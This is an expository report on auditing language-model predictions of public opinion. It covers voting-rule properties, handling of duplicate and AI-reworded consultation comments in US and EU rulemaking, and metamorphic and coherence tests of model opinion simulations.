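The results are more encouraging in real votes. Delemazure analysed 2,581 groups in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their opinions. When all five ranked two statements next to each other, instant-runoff voting passed the full test for every pair, and the Borda count passed it for 91%. When one of the five separated the pair, the pass rates fell to 85% and 71%. A rule that is independent of perfect clones is therefore still the safer choice.

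However, these clones may not have meant the same thing. About 37% of the groups had at least one pair of perfect clones, but random rankings by five people would produce such a pair 17% of the time. Procaccia and colleagues define similarity by the content of the options, whereas Delemazure defines it by how people rank them, so options can be similar under one definition but not the other.

Near-clones are especially likely when a language model predicts the rankings. Even if every real person would rank two wordings of a rule next to each other, a predictor that is sensitive to small changes in phrasing may put another rule between them. The guarantee that comes with a clone-independent voting rule then no longer applies. Even if the company uses such a voting rule, an auditor should therefore add and remove paraphrases and check whether the winner changes.

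### Can a voting rule ignore repeated identities?

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from casting extra votes under other names. Majority voting fails this test because an extra vote can break a tie. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified the rules that pass it, treat all options alike, and never give anyone a reason not to vote. Each of these rules chooses an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if the voters disagree.

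These rules barely respond to voters' preferences. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that even the best of them flips a coin when one option has 100 votes and the other has 1.

A short proof in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) helps explain why the result is so severe. Suppose Ana has voted and Ben, who has the same preferences, now joins. Ana can't prefer the outcome with Ben's vote, because then she could have gained by casting that vote herself under a false name. Ben can't prefer the outcome without his vote, because then he would have done better not to vote. Since they rank all the options identically, the outcome must be the same either way. A rule that removes every incentive to submit identical votes must therefore ignore the vote of every real person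 who has the same preferences as someone who has already voted.

Wagman and Conitzer found a partial escape for choices between two options, which is to make extra votes costly. A person might have to open another account, for example. Let c be the cost of each extra vote as a fraction of what a voter gains if their side wins, and let x_A and x_B be the numbers of votes. If A is level or ahead and both options have some votes, the best false-name-proof rule chooses A with probability:

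P(A) = min{1, ½ + c(x_A − x_B)}

Another vote raises A's chances by at most c and costs c, so it is never worth buying. If c is 0.15, a lead of four votes guarantees victory. Large electorates rarely produce near-ties, so the chance that this rule agrees with the majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. But if software reduced the cost to 0.001, only a lead of at least 500 votes would guarantee victory.

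The rule also fails if people cooperate. Suppose there are two votes for each option and c is 0.15. If both A supporters buy an extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer designed another rule to prevent this, but it is much less responsive. In very large electorates, it goes against the majority at least 40% of the time when c is 0.1 and between a third and two-thirds of people favour A.

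### How ten copies can earn a place on the slate

False identities can also change a proportional slate. Under Fish and colleagues' standard, a group has a claim to a statement if it has at least n/k members and they would all rate the same statement highly. Here n is the number of participants and k is the number of statements in the slate. With 100 participants and five statements, the quota is 20. In the invented example below, one group has 20 members and another has 12.

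| | Participants counted | Quota | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original consultation | 100 | 20 | 12, too small | 20, just enough |
| Ten false copies join the smaller group | 110 | 22 | 22, just enough | 20, too small |
| Ten real newcomers join the smaller group | 110 | 22 | 22, just enough | 20, too small |

The copies do two kinds of damage, because they give the smaller group a claim to a statement and take away the larger group's. The process may still choose a statement that the larger group likes, but no longer has to. In general, a group of g people needs m copies, where:

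m ≥ (n − kg)/(k − 1)

The group of 12 would need (100 − 60)/4 = 10 copies. A single person would need 24, since 25 out of 124 is just above the new quota of 24.8.

Ten real newcomers would produce the same numbers as the false copies, but the new slate would then be correct rather than an artifact. If the texts are the same, analyzing them can't distinguish the two cases. The company needs evidence about who sent them, such as verified accounts.

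Merging identical texts doesn't solve the problem. It would count ten people who signed the same letter as one, a risk government agencies also face with form letters. It would also miss copies that one person reworded with software.

Repetition in the finished slate can be correct too. Boehmer and colleagues describe nine people who hold one view and a tenth who holds the opposite. They argue that giving the two views equal space would be highly misleading, and their standard gives nine-tenths of the space to the majority view. Fish and colleagues allow a slate to contain the same statement more than once. A filter that deletes similar statements could therefore take away space that a large group is due.

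An auditor can still test whether a predictor uses evidence about who sent a submission. One prompt could say that ten identical letters came from ten verified participants, and another that they all came from one person. If the target is the share of participants who approve, the letters should count as ten people in the first case and one in the second. A predictor that gives the same answer to both prompts is under-sensitive to the number of people who sent the letters.

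## How much should identical submissions count in practice?

Government agencies have dealt with form letters for decades. In the 1990s, identical comments reportedly kept some offices' fax machines busy for days. A company that gives a preference predictor the submissions from a public consultation must likewise decide how much the second, tenth and thousandth copy of a letter should count.

How much identical submissions should count depends on whether they are treated as arguments or as signs of support. A warning that chatbots might reveal people's medical details is no more convincing after 600 people have sent the same letter. But if 600 different people really signed the letter, the copies show that all of them were willing to support it publicly.

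### What a form letter tells an agency

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must generally publish a proposed rule, invite "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and consider what they receive. Courts also require them to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. One letter that raises such an issue creates that duty, and more identical copies add nothing to it.

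Garbow and McDermott (2014), in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, argue that the copies are still useful. Both were senior lawyers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They compare signing a group's letter to clicking "agree" on its analysis. Signing shows how widely people value the analysis, though it doesn't make the analysis more accurate. The number of letters also shows how many people know about an issue. The EPA received three million comments in favour of reducing carbon pollution, but only tens of thousands in favour of reducing nutrient pollution in Florida's waters. Still, Garbow and McDermott don't think a majority of comments should determine the rule.

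The law professor Richard Pierce sees much less value in the copies. He explains why in a statement attached to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Pierce writes that comments which merely state support or opposition "have no value in an agency's decision-making process", because agencies must base rules on evidence and because the number of comments isn't a reliable measure of public opinion. Only the second reason matters to a company that wants to predict approval, since it wants to know what people think, not which rule has the best evidence behind it.

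Nina Mendelson, in another statement attached to the recommendation, agrees that rulemaking isn't a vote but thinks views can matter. They are relevant when an agency has to weigh recreation against mining on public land, for example, though public affection for an animal isn't directly relevant to whether it is endangered. She suggests treating a large volume of comments as a warning that the agency should investigate further. She also points out that regulated companies usually hire lawyers to write their comments, and agencies still attribute those views to the companies. By her argument, agencies should also attribute the views in a group's letter to the people who sign it.

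### How the US and the EU handle copies

ACUS recommends that agencies use software to group identical comments. An agency may post just one example of each letter online, but any total it reports should include all the copies. If it has the resources, it should also report the number of copies separately. Campaigns may submit one letter with many signatures instead of many letters. According to a footnote, the recommendation doesn't address how much weight, if any, the numbers deserve. ACUS's recommendations also aren't binding, according to its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021).

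Randolph May, a senior fellow at the Conference, supported the recommendation on the understanding that it left this question open. In his statement, he endorsed Pierce's concern that people wrongly see the comment process as a "plebiscite", and asked the Conference to consider curbing mass computer-generated form comments. His main example was the 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The proceeding attracted about 22 million comments, 18 million of which New York's attorney general classed as fake. One college student filed 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, while internet providers paid consultants $8.2 million to generate comments against it. A predictor that treated those comments as a poll would mostly have measured how much software and money each side used.

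Even genuine campaigns may have little direct influence on agencies. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns in US rulemaking, found little evidence that they directly help the groups that organise them. Groups did better when more members of Congress took their side, but public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, and legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions. The study notes that the effect is hard to measure because groups may choose when to campaign according to their chances of success. In any case, an agency's decision to ignore a letter doesn't show that the people who signed it were insincere.

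The European Commission reports campaigns separately. Its guidance on analysing responses is Tool #54 in its *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023). *Campaigns and Consultations*, from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), explains that officials should look for responses that are the same on every closed question, or almost the same on the open ones. According to EIPA, ten or more identical responses suggest a campaign, which officials should analyse separately, presenting the results in the report that summarises the consultation.

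This separation matters a lot when most responses come from campaigns. A consultation on sustainable corporate governance received 472,066 responses, only 855 of which were not part of a campaign. Officials could learn almost nothing about those 855 from an overall average.

The rule of ten can also flag independent responses as a campaign. A questionnaire with five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible sets of answers, so even if 1,000 people answered independently, each set would average about 31 responses. The rule is much more reliable for long questionnaires and written answers.

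### Why a count isn't a poll

People decide for themselves whether to comment, and opponents of a proposal may be more motivated than supporters. Let s be the chance that a supporter comments and o the chance that an opponent does. On average:

(supporters ÷ opponents) among commenters = (supporters ÷ opponents) in the population × s/o

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, analysed about 70,000 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings. About 59.5% of the comments expressed explicit opposition and 25.8% explicit support, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. That ratio could arise if the public opposed the proposals by 2.3 to 1 and both sides were equally likely to comment, or if the public were evenly split and opponents were 2.3 times as likely to comment. Collecting more comments wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a larger sample doesn't change how likely each side is to comment. The researchers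 chose these rulemakings partly for the attention they had attracted, and explicit opposition was 19 percentage points more common in them than in a sample of other EPA rulemakings.

People also have to hear about a consultation before they can respond. The EU's auditors concluded in *‘Have your say!’* (2019) that the Commission's consultations engaged citizens but that its outreach fell short. Markeviciute (2026) reports that when the Commission more recently asked the public how to improve its rules on consultation and impact assessment, most of the 286 respondents wanted to keep these tools strong. They may be right, but people who chose to respond probably like consultations more than most people do.

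A count is more informative if the company knows who sent each submission and how many people could have sent one. Suppose a population has N members, of whom a have verifiably expressed support and b have verifiably expressed opposition. The true share of supporters must then satisfy:

a/N ≤ share of supporters ≤ 1 − b/N

If 900 of a union's 1,000 members sign a letter in favour of a rule, at least 90% of the members support it, whatever the other 100 think. If 900 Americans sign the same letter, the minimum share of Americans who support the rule is practically zero. Even if all 472,066 responses to the EU consultation came from different EU residents, those people would make up only about 0.1% of the population. To estimate opinion in a group that large, a company needs a random sample or good evidence about how commenters differ from everybody else.

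Verifying a commenter's identity is harder than checking that the commenter is human. ACUS recommends tools such as reCAPTCHA to check that commenters are human, but distinguishes them from tools that require commenters to prove who they are. One person can pass reCAPTCHA repeatedly and enter a different name each time.

### How software finds copies, and what it misses

A common way to find copies is to split each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles. "I oppose this rule today" contains three shingles of three words each, starting with "I oppose this". The similarity of two texts is the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either text:

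J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A technique called MinHash estimates J from a short numerical summary of each text, which makes it practical to search millions of comments.

This method can merge letters that disagree and fail to merge copies. Suppose a letter has 102 words and therefore 100 three-word shingles, all different. Adding "not" in the middle breaks two shingles and creates three, so J = 98/103, or 0.95. Software that merges texts with a similarity of at least 0.7, the threshold Fan and Yao used, would treat a letter supporting the rule and a letter opposing it as copies. But if a campaign replaces six well-spaced words with synonyms, 18 shingles change and J falls to 82/118, or 0.69. The software would count the two versions of the letter as independent.

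For *DOCKET*, a dataset of comments on US federal rules, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used MinHash to sort 10.8 million comments from the government's main comment website into 7.9 million clusters. Of these clusters, 98.7% contained a single comment, but 424 had more than 1,000 comments each and together made up 20.3% of all comments. The largest contained about 98,000 copies of a comment on a 2017 review of national monuments. If an analyst counts each cluster once, the combined weight of those 424 falls from 20.3% to about 0.005%.

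Counting each cluster once suits the dataset's purpose of studying what commenters argue and how agencies respond. But Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that some campaigns use software to reorder sentences or swap in synonyms, and that MinHash treats the results as different comments. So the real share of campaign letters is probably higher than the share found by clustering.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 1,260 comments about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. They converted each text to lower case, removed the punctuation and compared the first 500 characters. They found that 475 of the comments were near-copies of nine templates. This method misses a copied letter if the sender personalised the opening. It also merges letters that open identically, even if the senders then add very different stories.

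The study mainly examined whether language models interpret comments the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Medium classified each comment as for or against the proposal and identified its main argument. In one test they described the argument in their own words, and in another they chose from 17 categories written by experts.

| Result for each comment | Own words | Expert categories |
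|---|---|---|
| All four models gave the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models gave two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models gave three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| The models disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, the models identified support or opposition correctly about 91% to 97% of the time. With the expert categories, they chose the same theme as the researchers only 41% to 70% of the time. So an agency could get similar tallies of support from different models but very different accounts of people's reasons. Najera and colleagues argue that such disagreements often mean a comment has several reasonable interpretations, and that staff should read those comments themselves. A human annotator who reconsidered 40 comments after seeing the models' labels changed 21 labels, nine of them to ideas that neither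 the annotator nor the models had suggested at first.

The researchers removed copies before choosing those 40 comments, but not before calculating the percentages in the table. More than a third of the comments used for each percentage therefore come from nine templates. If the models disagree about a popular template, the same disagreement may count dozens of times.

Removing copies doesn't always change a study's conclusions. Fan and Yao examined over 12,000 individual requirements in proposed EPA rules. The agency revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five comments had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. About a third of the comments that addressed any requirement belonged to clusters of near-identical letters. When the researchers counted each cluster as one comment, the gap grew to 21.0 points.

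The gap grew because 19 of the 168 heavily discussed requirements had reached five comments only because copies were counted. The published figures imply that the EPA revised only about eight of those 19, so moving them to the other group raised the revision rate among the remaining 149. But when Fan and Yao compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the relationship between comments and revisions was statistically inconclusive with or without the copies. Their results don't show that comments caused the revisions.

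Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, removed duplicate comments altogether. They were studying what evidence people cite in comments on US AI policy, and reasoned that duplicates add no analytical information. They also excluded comments shorter than two pages. Individuals had written at least 80% of those, and most of the rest were form comments. This left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments they had collected.

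This is sensible for a study of citations, since copying a letter doesn't add a new source. But it would lose information useful for predicting preferences, as one pair of near-duplicate letters in the paper shows. Both object to AI companies using creative work without permission. One signer is a skilled artist in the animation industry, and the other owns a small business with clients in entertainment. Anyone estimating how different occupations feel about the issue should count both.

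### One consultation counted three ways

Suppose a company holds a consultation on the rule "A chatbot may remember personal details by default" and receives 1,000 submissions. People wrote 300 of them in their own words, with 180 for the rule and 120 against. Another 600 are copies of one letter against the rule, and 100 are copies of one letter in favour. For simplicity, assume that predicted support equals the share of submissions in the prompt that favour the rule.

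| Method | For | Against | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every submission | 280 | 720 | 28% |
| Count each text once | 181 | 121 | 60% |
| Report both | 180 individual letters and 100 copies | 120 individual letters and 600 copies | 60% among individual letters, 28% overall |

When the company removes the copies, measured support rises from 28% to 60%, although nobody has changed their mind. If all 1,000 submissions come from different people and the goal is to measure support among participants, 28% is correct. The 60% is the share of distinct texts that favour the rule, not the share of people who do. Neither figure is a sound estimate of support among the general public.

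Reporting both figures also makes it easier to correct mistakes. Suppose the company later finds that 200 of the people named on the letters against the rule never signed them. Support among genuine participants is then 280 out of 800, or 35%. The company couldn't have made this correction if it had kept only one copy of each letter, without the names.

### When AI rewrites the letter

Now suppose the campaign against the rule uses a language model to reword all 600 of its letters, while the campaign in favour keeps sending identical ones. Support is still 28% if every submission is counted. But software that merges only near-identical texts now counts 181 letters for the rule and 720 against, so support falls to 20%. Removing copies, which was meant to limit the influence of campaigns, now favours the campaign that reworded its letters.

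It may also be unclear whether a reworded letter is a copy. One person might use a chatbot to write 600 letters under invented names. A campaign's website might ask 600 people for a sentence about their experience and have a model write a letter based on each sentence. Or 600 people who have never heard of the campaign might each list their objections and ask a chatbot to turn them into a letter. The three sets of letters could look very similar, but the first represents one person and each of the others represents 600.

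ACUS defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substantive content comes from software rather than a human, and recommends flagging such comments where feasible. This definition clearly covers the comments from the person with 600 invented names. It arguably doesn't cover comments from people who supply their own objections and have a chatbot write them up, though a detector based only on writing style might flag those too. *DOCKET* didn't try to identify AI-written comments.

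People who use chatbots may also make similar arguments without coordinating. Spangher and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, to comment on real proposals. The models were fairly good at imitating the style of public comments but much worse at making the same points. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were procedural and only 0.8% drew on experience, compared with 16% and 5.8% of human claims. The models had no real person's objections to work from, so these figures probably exaggerate how alike AI-assisted letters would be. Even so, when two letters make the same argument, the cause may be a shared chatbot rather than a shared campaign.

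Comparing texts by meaning instead of wording would catch more reworded letters, but it would also merge people who independently hold the same view. The company therefore needs information from outside the text. Regulations.gov has a channel for organisations to submit comments in bulk, which helps agencies identify the source of large batches. A company could offer a similar channel and ask each participant whether they used suggested wording or an AI tool.

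The company could also contact a random sample of the people named on the letters. If 40 out of 50 confirmed that they had signed, it could estimate that about 80% of the signatures were genuine, with a margin of error of about 11 points. This works no matter who or what wrote the letters, but non-replies are hard to interpret, because someone who doesn't reply may not exist or may just be busy.

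## How do auditors specify the relations, and where do they disagree?

Once auditors have decided how a prediction should respond to an edit, they have to write this down precisely enough for software to check it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use an if-then statement:

R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′))

R_in describes how the edited input must relate to the original, and R_out describes how the two outputs must then relate. For example, if x′ is a paraphrase of x, the two predictions must be within 3 points of each other. A test reports a fault when R_in holds and R_out doesn't. The result can be wrong if the edit isn't a paraphrase, if the software compares the outputs incorrectly, or if the if-then rule itself is false.

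Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers on testing language software, leaving out papers that tested only for bias. These relations most often require the output to stay the same. For predictions about groups, auditors can also require the numbers to add up.

### Averages that can't be right

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, tested whether models' predictions for men, women and the average person were consistent. The models rated, from 1 to 6, how likely a claim was to harm some demographic groups more than others, which could help fact-checkers decide what to check first. If a model predicts an average rating of 2 from men and 4 from women, it can't sensibly predict 5 for the two groups combined, because their combined average must lie between 2 and 4 whatever the mix of men and women.

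Let μ be a predicted average rating and q the share of men in the combined population:

μ_all = q · μ_men + (1 − q) · μ_women, with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1

Solving for q gives the share of men that the three predictions imply:

q = (μ_all − μ_women) / (μ_men − μ_women)

In the example, q = (5 − 4)/(2 − 4) = −0.5, which is impossible. The weak test is whether q lies between 0 and 1 for a high enough share of the claims on a topic, such as 80%. The strong test is whether a single value of q fits every claim on the topic, as it should if all the predictions describe the same population.

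These invented predictions of approval for three chatbot rules pass the weak test and fail the strong one:

| Rule | Under 45 | 45 and over | All adults | Implied share under 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 46% | 20% |

Each prediction for all adults lies between the two group predictions, but the three are inconsistent because they require the share of adults under 45 to be 50%, 80% and 20%. An auditor who knows the real share can apply a stricter check. If it were 45%, the predictions for all adults should be 49%, 59% and 41%. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) applies this kind of check to subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, using weights from a US election survey.

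Neumann and colleagues ran both tests on six models and four divisive topics, with four ways of asking for the average opinion. Of the 96 combinations, 12 passed the weak test at the 80% threshold and two at 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test. They conclude that about 80% of the averages were more extreme than the predictions for either gender, but that figure seems to come from the strong test, which a model can fail even if every average falls between those two predictions.

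Noise may also cause some failures of the weak test. If a model predicts nearly the same rating for men, women and everybody, random variation decides their order, and the prediction for everybody falls in the middle only about a third of the time. The strong test becomes too easy to pass when the two group predictions are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero and q varies wildly. This may be why Llama 3 passed the strong test but failed the weak one on claims about Black Americans, which would be impossible with exact predictions.

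Auditors also need a rule for when the predictions for men and women are identical. In an earlier draft of the paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) set q to μ_all − μ_women in that case. If both predictions were 3 and the average (μ_all) was 3.5, q would be 0.5, which looks like an even mix even though the average is too high.

### Obvious claims and divisive claims

Neumann and colleagues' other check uses topics on which experts already have firm expectations. Men and women should give the same ratings to harmless claims that are obviously true or false, such as "A circle is round", but different ratings to claims about abortion, where earlier research found gender differences in opinion.

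The table shows the predicted gap, calculated as women's average rating minus men's. An asterisk means that the number differs significantly from zero.

| Model | Gap on obvious claims | Gap on abortion claims | Abortion gap minus human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.45* | 3.42* | +1.65* |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.36* | 2.05* | +0.28 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.72* | 2.37* | +0.60 |
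| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.07 | −1.70* |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12* | 0.43* | −1.34* |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11* | −0.10 | −1.89* |
| Llama 3 | −0.29* | 0.13* | −1.65* |
| Mistral Large | 0.03 | 0.53 | −1.24* |
| Titan | 0.33* | 0.61* | −1.16* |

A model passed if it had no asterisk in the first column of numbers and an asterisk in the second. No model met both conditions. GPT-4 and Mistral Large passed only on the obvious claims, GPT-5-mini failed both parts, and the other six passed only on abortion.

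The relation for abortion is very loose, because it requires only that the gap isn't zero. GPT-4.1 passed with a gap of 0.43 on the six-point scale, about a quarter of the gap among the people who rated the same claims (about 1.77, calculated from the 1.34 difference between the two gaps). Llama 3 passed with only 7% of the human gap. Mistral Large had a larger gap than either model but failed, because its gap varied too much between claims to be significant.

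A magnitude relation would give very different results. If the predicted gender gap had to be within half a point of the human one, only the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would pass. But that version isn't a good predictor in general, since it exaggerated the gap by more than a point for claims about entertainment and US politics.

The human gap of 1.77 is uncertain. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), who collected the data, report in *Diverse, but Divisive* that the ratings came from just 27 online workers and that men gave 69% of them. The 19 abortion claims received 119 ratings from men and 61 from women, or about three per claim from women. The 2026 paper points out that this imbalance doesn't bias the gap, because it averages men's and women's ratings separately. But with so few women, one or two unusual raters could change the gap a lot.

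The national survey behind the experts' expectation found a much smaller gap between women and men than the workers' 1.77 points on a six-point scale. In 2020, 51.4% of American women and 42.8% of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights. That difference is about 0.17 standard deviations, while the workers' gap is at least 0.7. The survey asked a different question, so it doesn't show that the workers' gap is wrong. But GPT-4.1's shortfall might be much smaller if the comparison used a larger and more representative sample.

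All nine models are also older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about current predictors. But they show that an audit can go out of date. The predicted abortion gap fell from 3.42 to 2.05 between two versions of GPT-3.5 released five months apart. In the 2025 draft, Neumann and colleagues traced this to the predictions for men, which shifted significantly, while those for women hardly changed. Auditors should therefore record the model version and repeat the tests after an update.

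### When the test is at fault

Cho and colleagues measured how often a broken relation reveals a real fault. They ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, covering tasks such as answering questions and judging sentiment. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 967 violations by hand (the paper's introduction gives 937) and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false alarms.

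The 38% figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so it isn't the false-alarm rate for all the violations. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing software, reports that the rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

The most common cause of false alarms was the edit to the input. In one test, a simulated misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model can't be expected to answer in the same way. Another major cause was the software that scored how similar two answers were in meaning. It often failed to match "unknown" with a differently worded admission of ignorance. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) observes that the similarity score then becomes part of the standard the model has to meet. Only one false alarm came from a relation that made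 no sense for the input.

That last figure may be too reassuring. If a tester replaces "great" with "superb" and the predicted sentiment rises, the edit could be at fault because the words aren't true synonyms, or the relation could be wrong to require that synonyms leave sentiment unchanged. Cho and colleagues note that such a swap may legitimately raise the score, and the same problem affects the "good" to "excellent" example from Zheng and colleagues. Relations for preference predictors are more open to dispute, because nobody has a reference answer for how much approval should change.

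Invalid relations can also be hard to repair. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote a test for Libyaml, a program that reads data files. The test reported a failure because its relation was wrong, even though Libyaml had worked correctly. ChatGPT's correction stopped the false alarms for inputs similar to the examples it had seen, but other inputs still triggered them.

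Repeating a test doesn't reliably expose a false alarm. When Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times, 21% of the violations they had judged to be real occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit. This is expected, since every run repeats the same bad edit. Auditors should read a sample of the edited prompts themselves, especially those that fail consistently.

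A relation can also hold when the model's original answer is wrong, which happened in about 27% of tests. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers, often because the model gave a similar wrong answer after the edit.

### Human data or logical coherence?

A coherence test takes few resources and works for rules that nobody has voted on. Neumann and colleagues also argue in the 2025 draft that human inconsistency doesn't excuse a failure, because a population's average can't fall outside the range of its groups' averages, even if individuals hold contradictory opinions.

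This applies to averages, not to how closely one person's opinions fit together. A simulation is at fault if it makes those opinions fit together more closely than real people's do. For example, Bang and colleagues cite research in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers.

One reason to rely on human data is that coherent predictions can still be wrong. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that partial checks can't rule out systematic bias. They cite a comparison of language models' results with those of 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

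For research that is meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a larger set of predictions. In its simplest form:

corrected estimate = average prediction − (average prediction for surveyed people − their average answer)

Suppose a predictor estimates 58% approval across 10,000 profiles. For 500 people who have answered the question themselves, it predicts 57% approval when the true figure is 51%. Subtracting this 6-point error gives a corrected estimate of 52%. This removes the bias if the 500 people represent the same population as the profiles, but it requires asking them about the specific rule, which a company with hundreds of rules can't do for each one.

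Neumann and colleagues found that the two standards can conflict. They fine-tuned the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 on average human ratings of 40 claims and tested it on the other 120. The fine-tuned model now met experts' expectations on both topics and matched the human gender gap on all ten, but its score on the weak coherence test fell from 44% to 19%.

Matching the human data doesn't make a coherence test redundant, because the human comparison measured only the gap between men and women. A model could predict the right gap and still be a full point too high for both, and a coherence test might reveal this.

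The coherence test is most useful for rejecting predictors, because it is easy to pass. A predictor that returns 50% for every group and rule is perfectly coherent. The 2025 draft warns against training models to pass the test, because a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes the goal.

### Should experts' expectations count?

Experts can specify a relation immediately, and auditors need only a few clear cases. In Neumann and colleagues' results, models' predictions on the clear cases also gave some indication of their errors elsewhere. The GPT-3.5 models, which predicted the largest gender gaps on abortion, tended to exaggerate gender differences on less divisive topics, while models that predicted small or no gaps on abortion tended to understate differences on divisive ones. This evidence is only suggestive because there were nine models, three of them versions of GPT-3.5.

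Experts may share the model's stereotypes, in which case their agreement with it proves little. Agreement with theory can also mislead. Hullman and colleagues report that language models often follow economists' predictions about rational choice more closely than people do, so a good fit with theory may mean the simulation is unrealistic.

A measured gap avoids this problem only if the measurement is good. An expert who knows the national survey might reasonably trust it over 61 ratings by a handful of women. Auditors could sensibly let experts specify the direction of a difference when they are confident about it, but require data before specifying its size. Auditors should then state that passing a directional relation doesn't show that the predicted gap is about the right size.

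### What should auditors conclude without evidence?

Suppose a predictor estimates that approval of a rule is 6 points lower among rural Americans than among urban Americans, and nobody has surveyed either group. Some auditors would treat the gap as a fault until somebody shows that the groups differ. The audit card that Ye and colleagues proposed tends toward this approach, since it counts a change as relevant only if human studies or established theory support it. This default is a reasonable safeguard against stereotyping because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a group difference.

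However, the lack of a study doesn't show there is no difference, and this default favours predictors that erase real differences. This is a realistic danger, since six of the nine models in Neumann and colleagues' study significantly understated the gender gap in people's views on abortion.

Giving no verdict when evidence is lacking is more accurate, but it can make an audit ineffective because evidence is scarcest for the new questions that companies most want to ask. A company could also avoid a bad result by never collecting evidence.

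The best default depends on the edit. Correcting a typing error or shuffling the order of a participant's survey answers can't change anyone's opinion of a rule, so the auditor can require invariance without a survey. For a new group label or a rewording that may change the proposal, the auditor should report the shift in the prediction without calling it right or wrong, and check whether it affects the decision. If the company adopts every rule with majority support in both groups, a gap between 71% and 65% doesn't affect the decision, but a gap between 53% and 47% does, so the company should survey people before relying on the second gap.

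### One pass mark or several?

A single pass mark makes predictors easy to compare and stops developers from loosening the standard after seeing the results. But any single pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. Raising it from 80% to 90% in the weak coherence test cut the number of passing combinations from 12 to 2.

Neumann and colleagues recommend choosing the test according to how the predictions will be used. They think the weak test may be enough for exploratory research, but want the strong one when an organisation uses predictions to allocate scarce resources, such as fact-checkers' time. They also consider an exaggerated gap more serious on an uncontroversial topic than on a divisive one.

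Chen and colleagues found that their models reproduced a group's overall spread of answers much better than they predicted individuals' answers, particularly when the prompt asked for the whole distribution. A company could therefore use such a model to estimate what share of a group supports a rule, even though it should not use the same model to predict how each member would vote.

Tolerances also affect whether an auditor more often misses real faults or raises false alarms. Cho and colleagues set their similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the real faults in a preliminary sample. Someone auditing a predictor for high-stakes decisions might prefer to catch more faults and spend longer sorting out false alarms.

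So tolerances should vary with the use. To prevent developers from choosing convenient ones, auditors can publish each tolerance and the reason for it before they run the test.

### Can an accurate prediction replace participation?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, set accuracy aside and ask what would be lost if a model correctly predicted people's views and voted for them. They list six things that democratic procedures provide:

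- equal standing
- public authorisation of those in power
- the chance to take part in civic life
- a way to settle conflicts that losers can accept
- opportunities to change one's mind by engaging with others
- better decisions through pooled knowledge

Predicting someone's current opinion, even perfectly, doesn't give them the experience of taking part. It also treats that opinion as fixed, although meeting people who disagree might have changed it. And people have much less reason to accept losing by an opaque model's calculation than by a majority vote, which anyone can understand.

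An audit can partly answer the last point by showing that irrelevant edits don't change the outcome, which gives people who lose out some assurance that it wasn't an accident of wording. But they still can't inspect the calculation as they could a vote count, and making the predictions more accurate wouldn't give them a say in the outcome.

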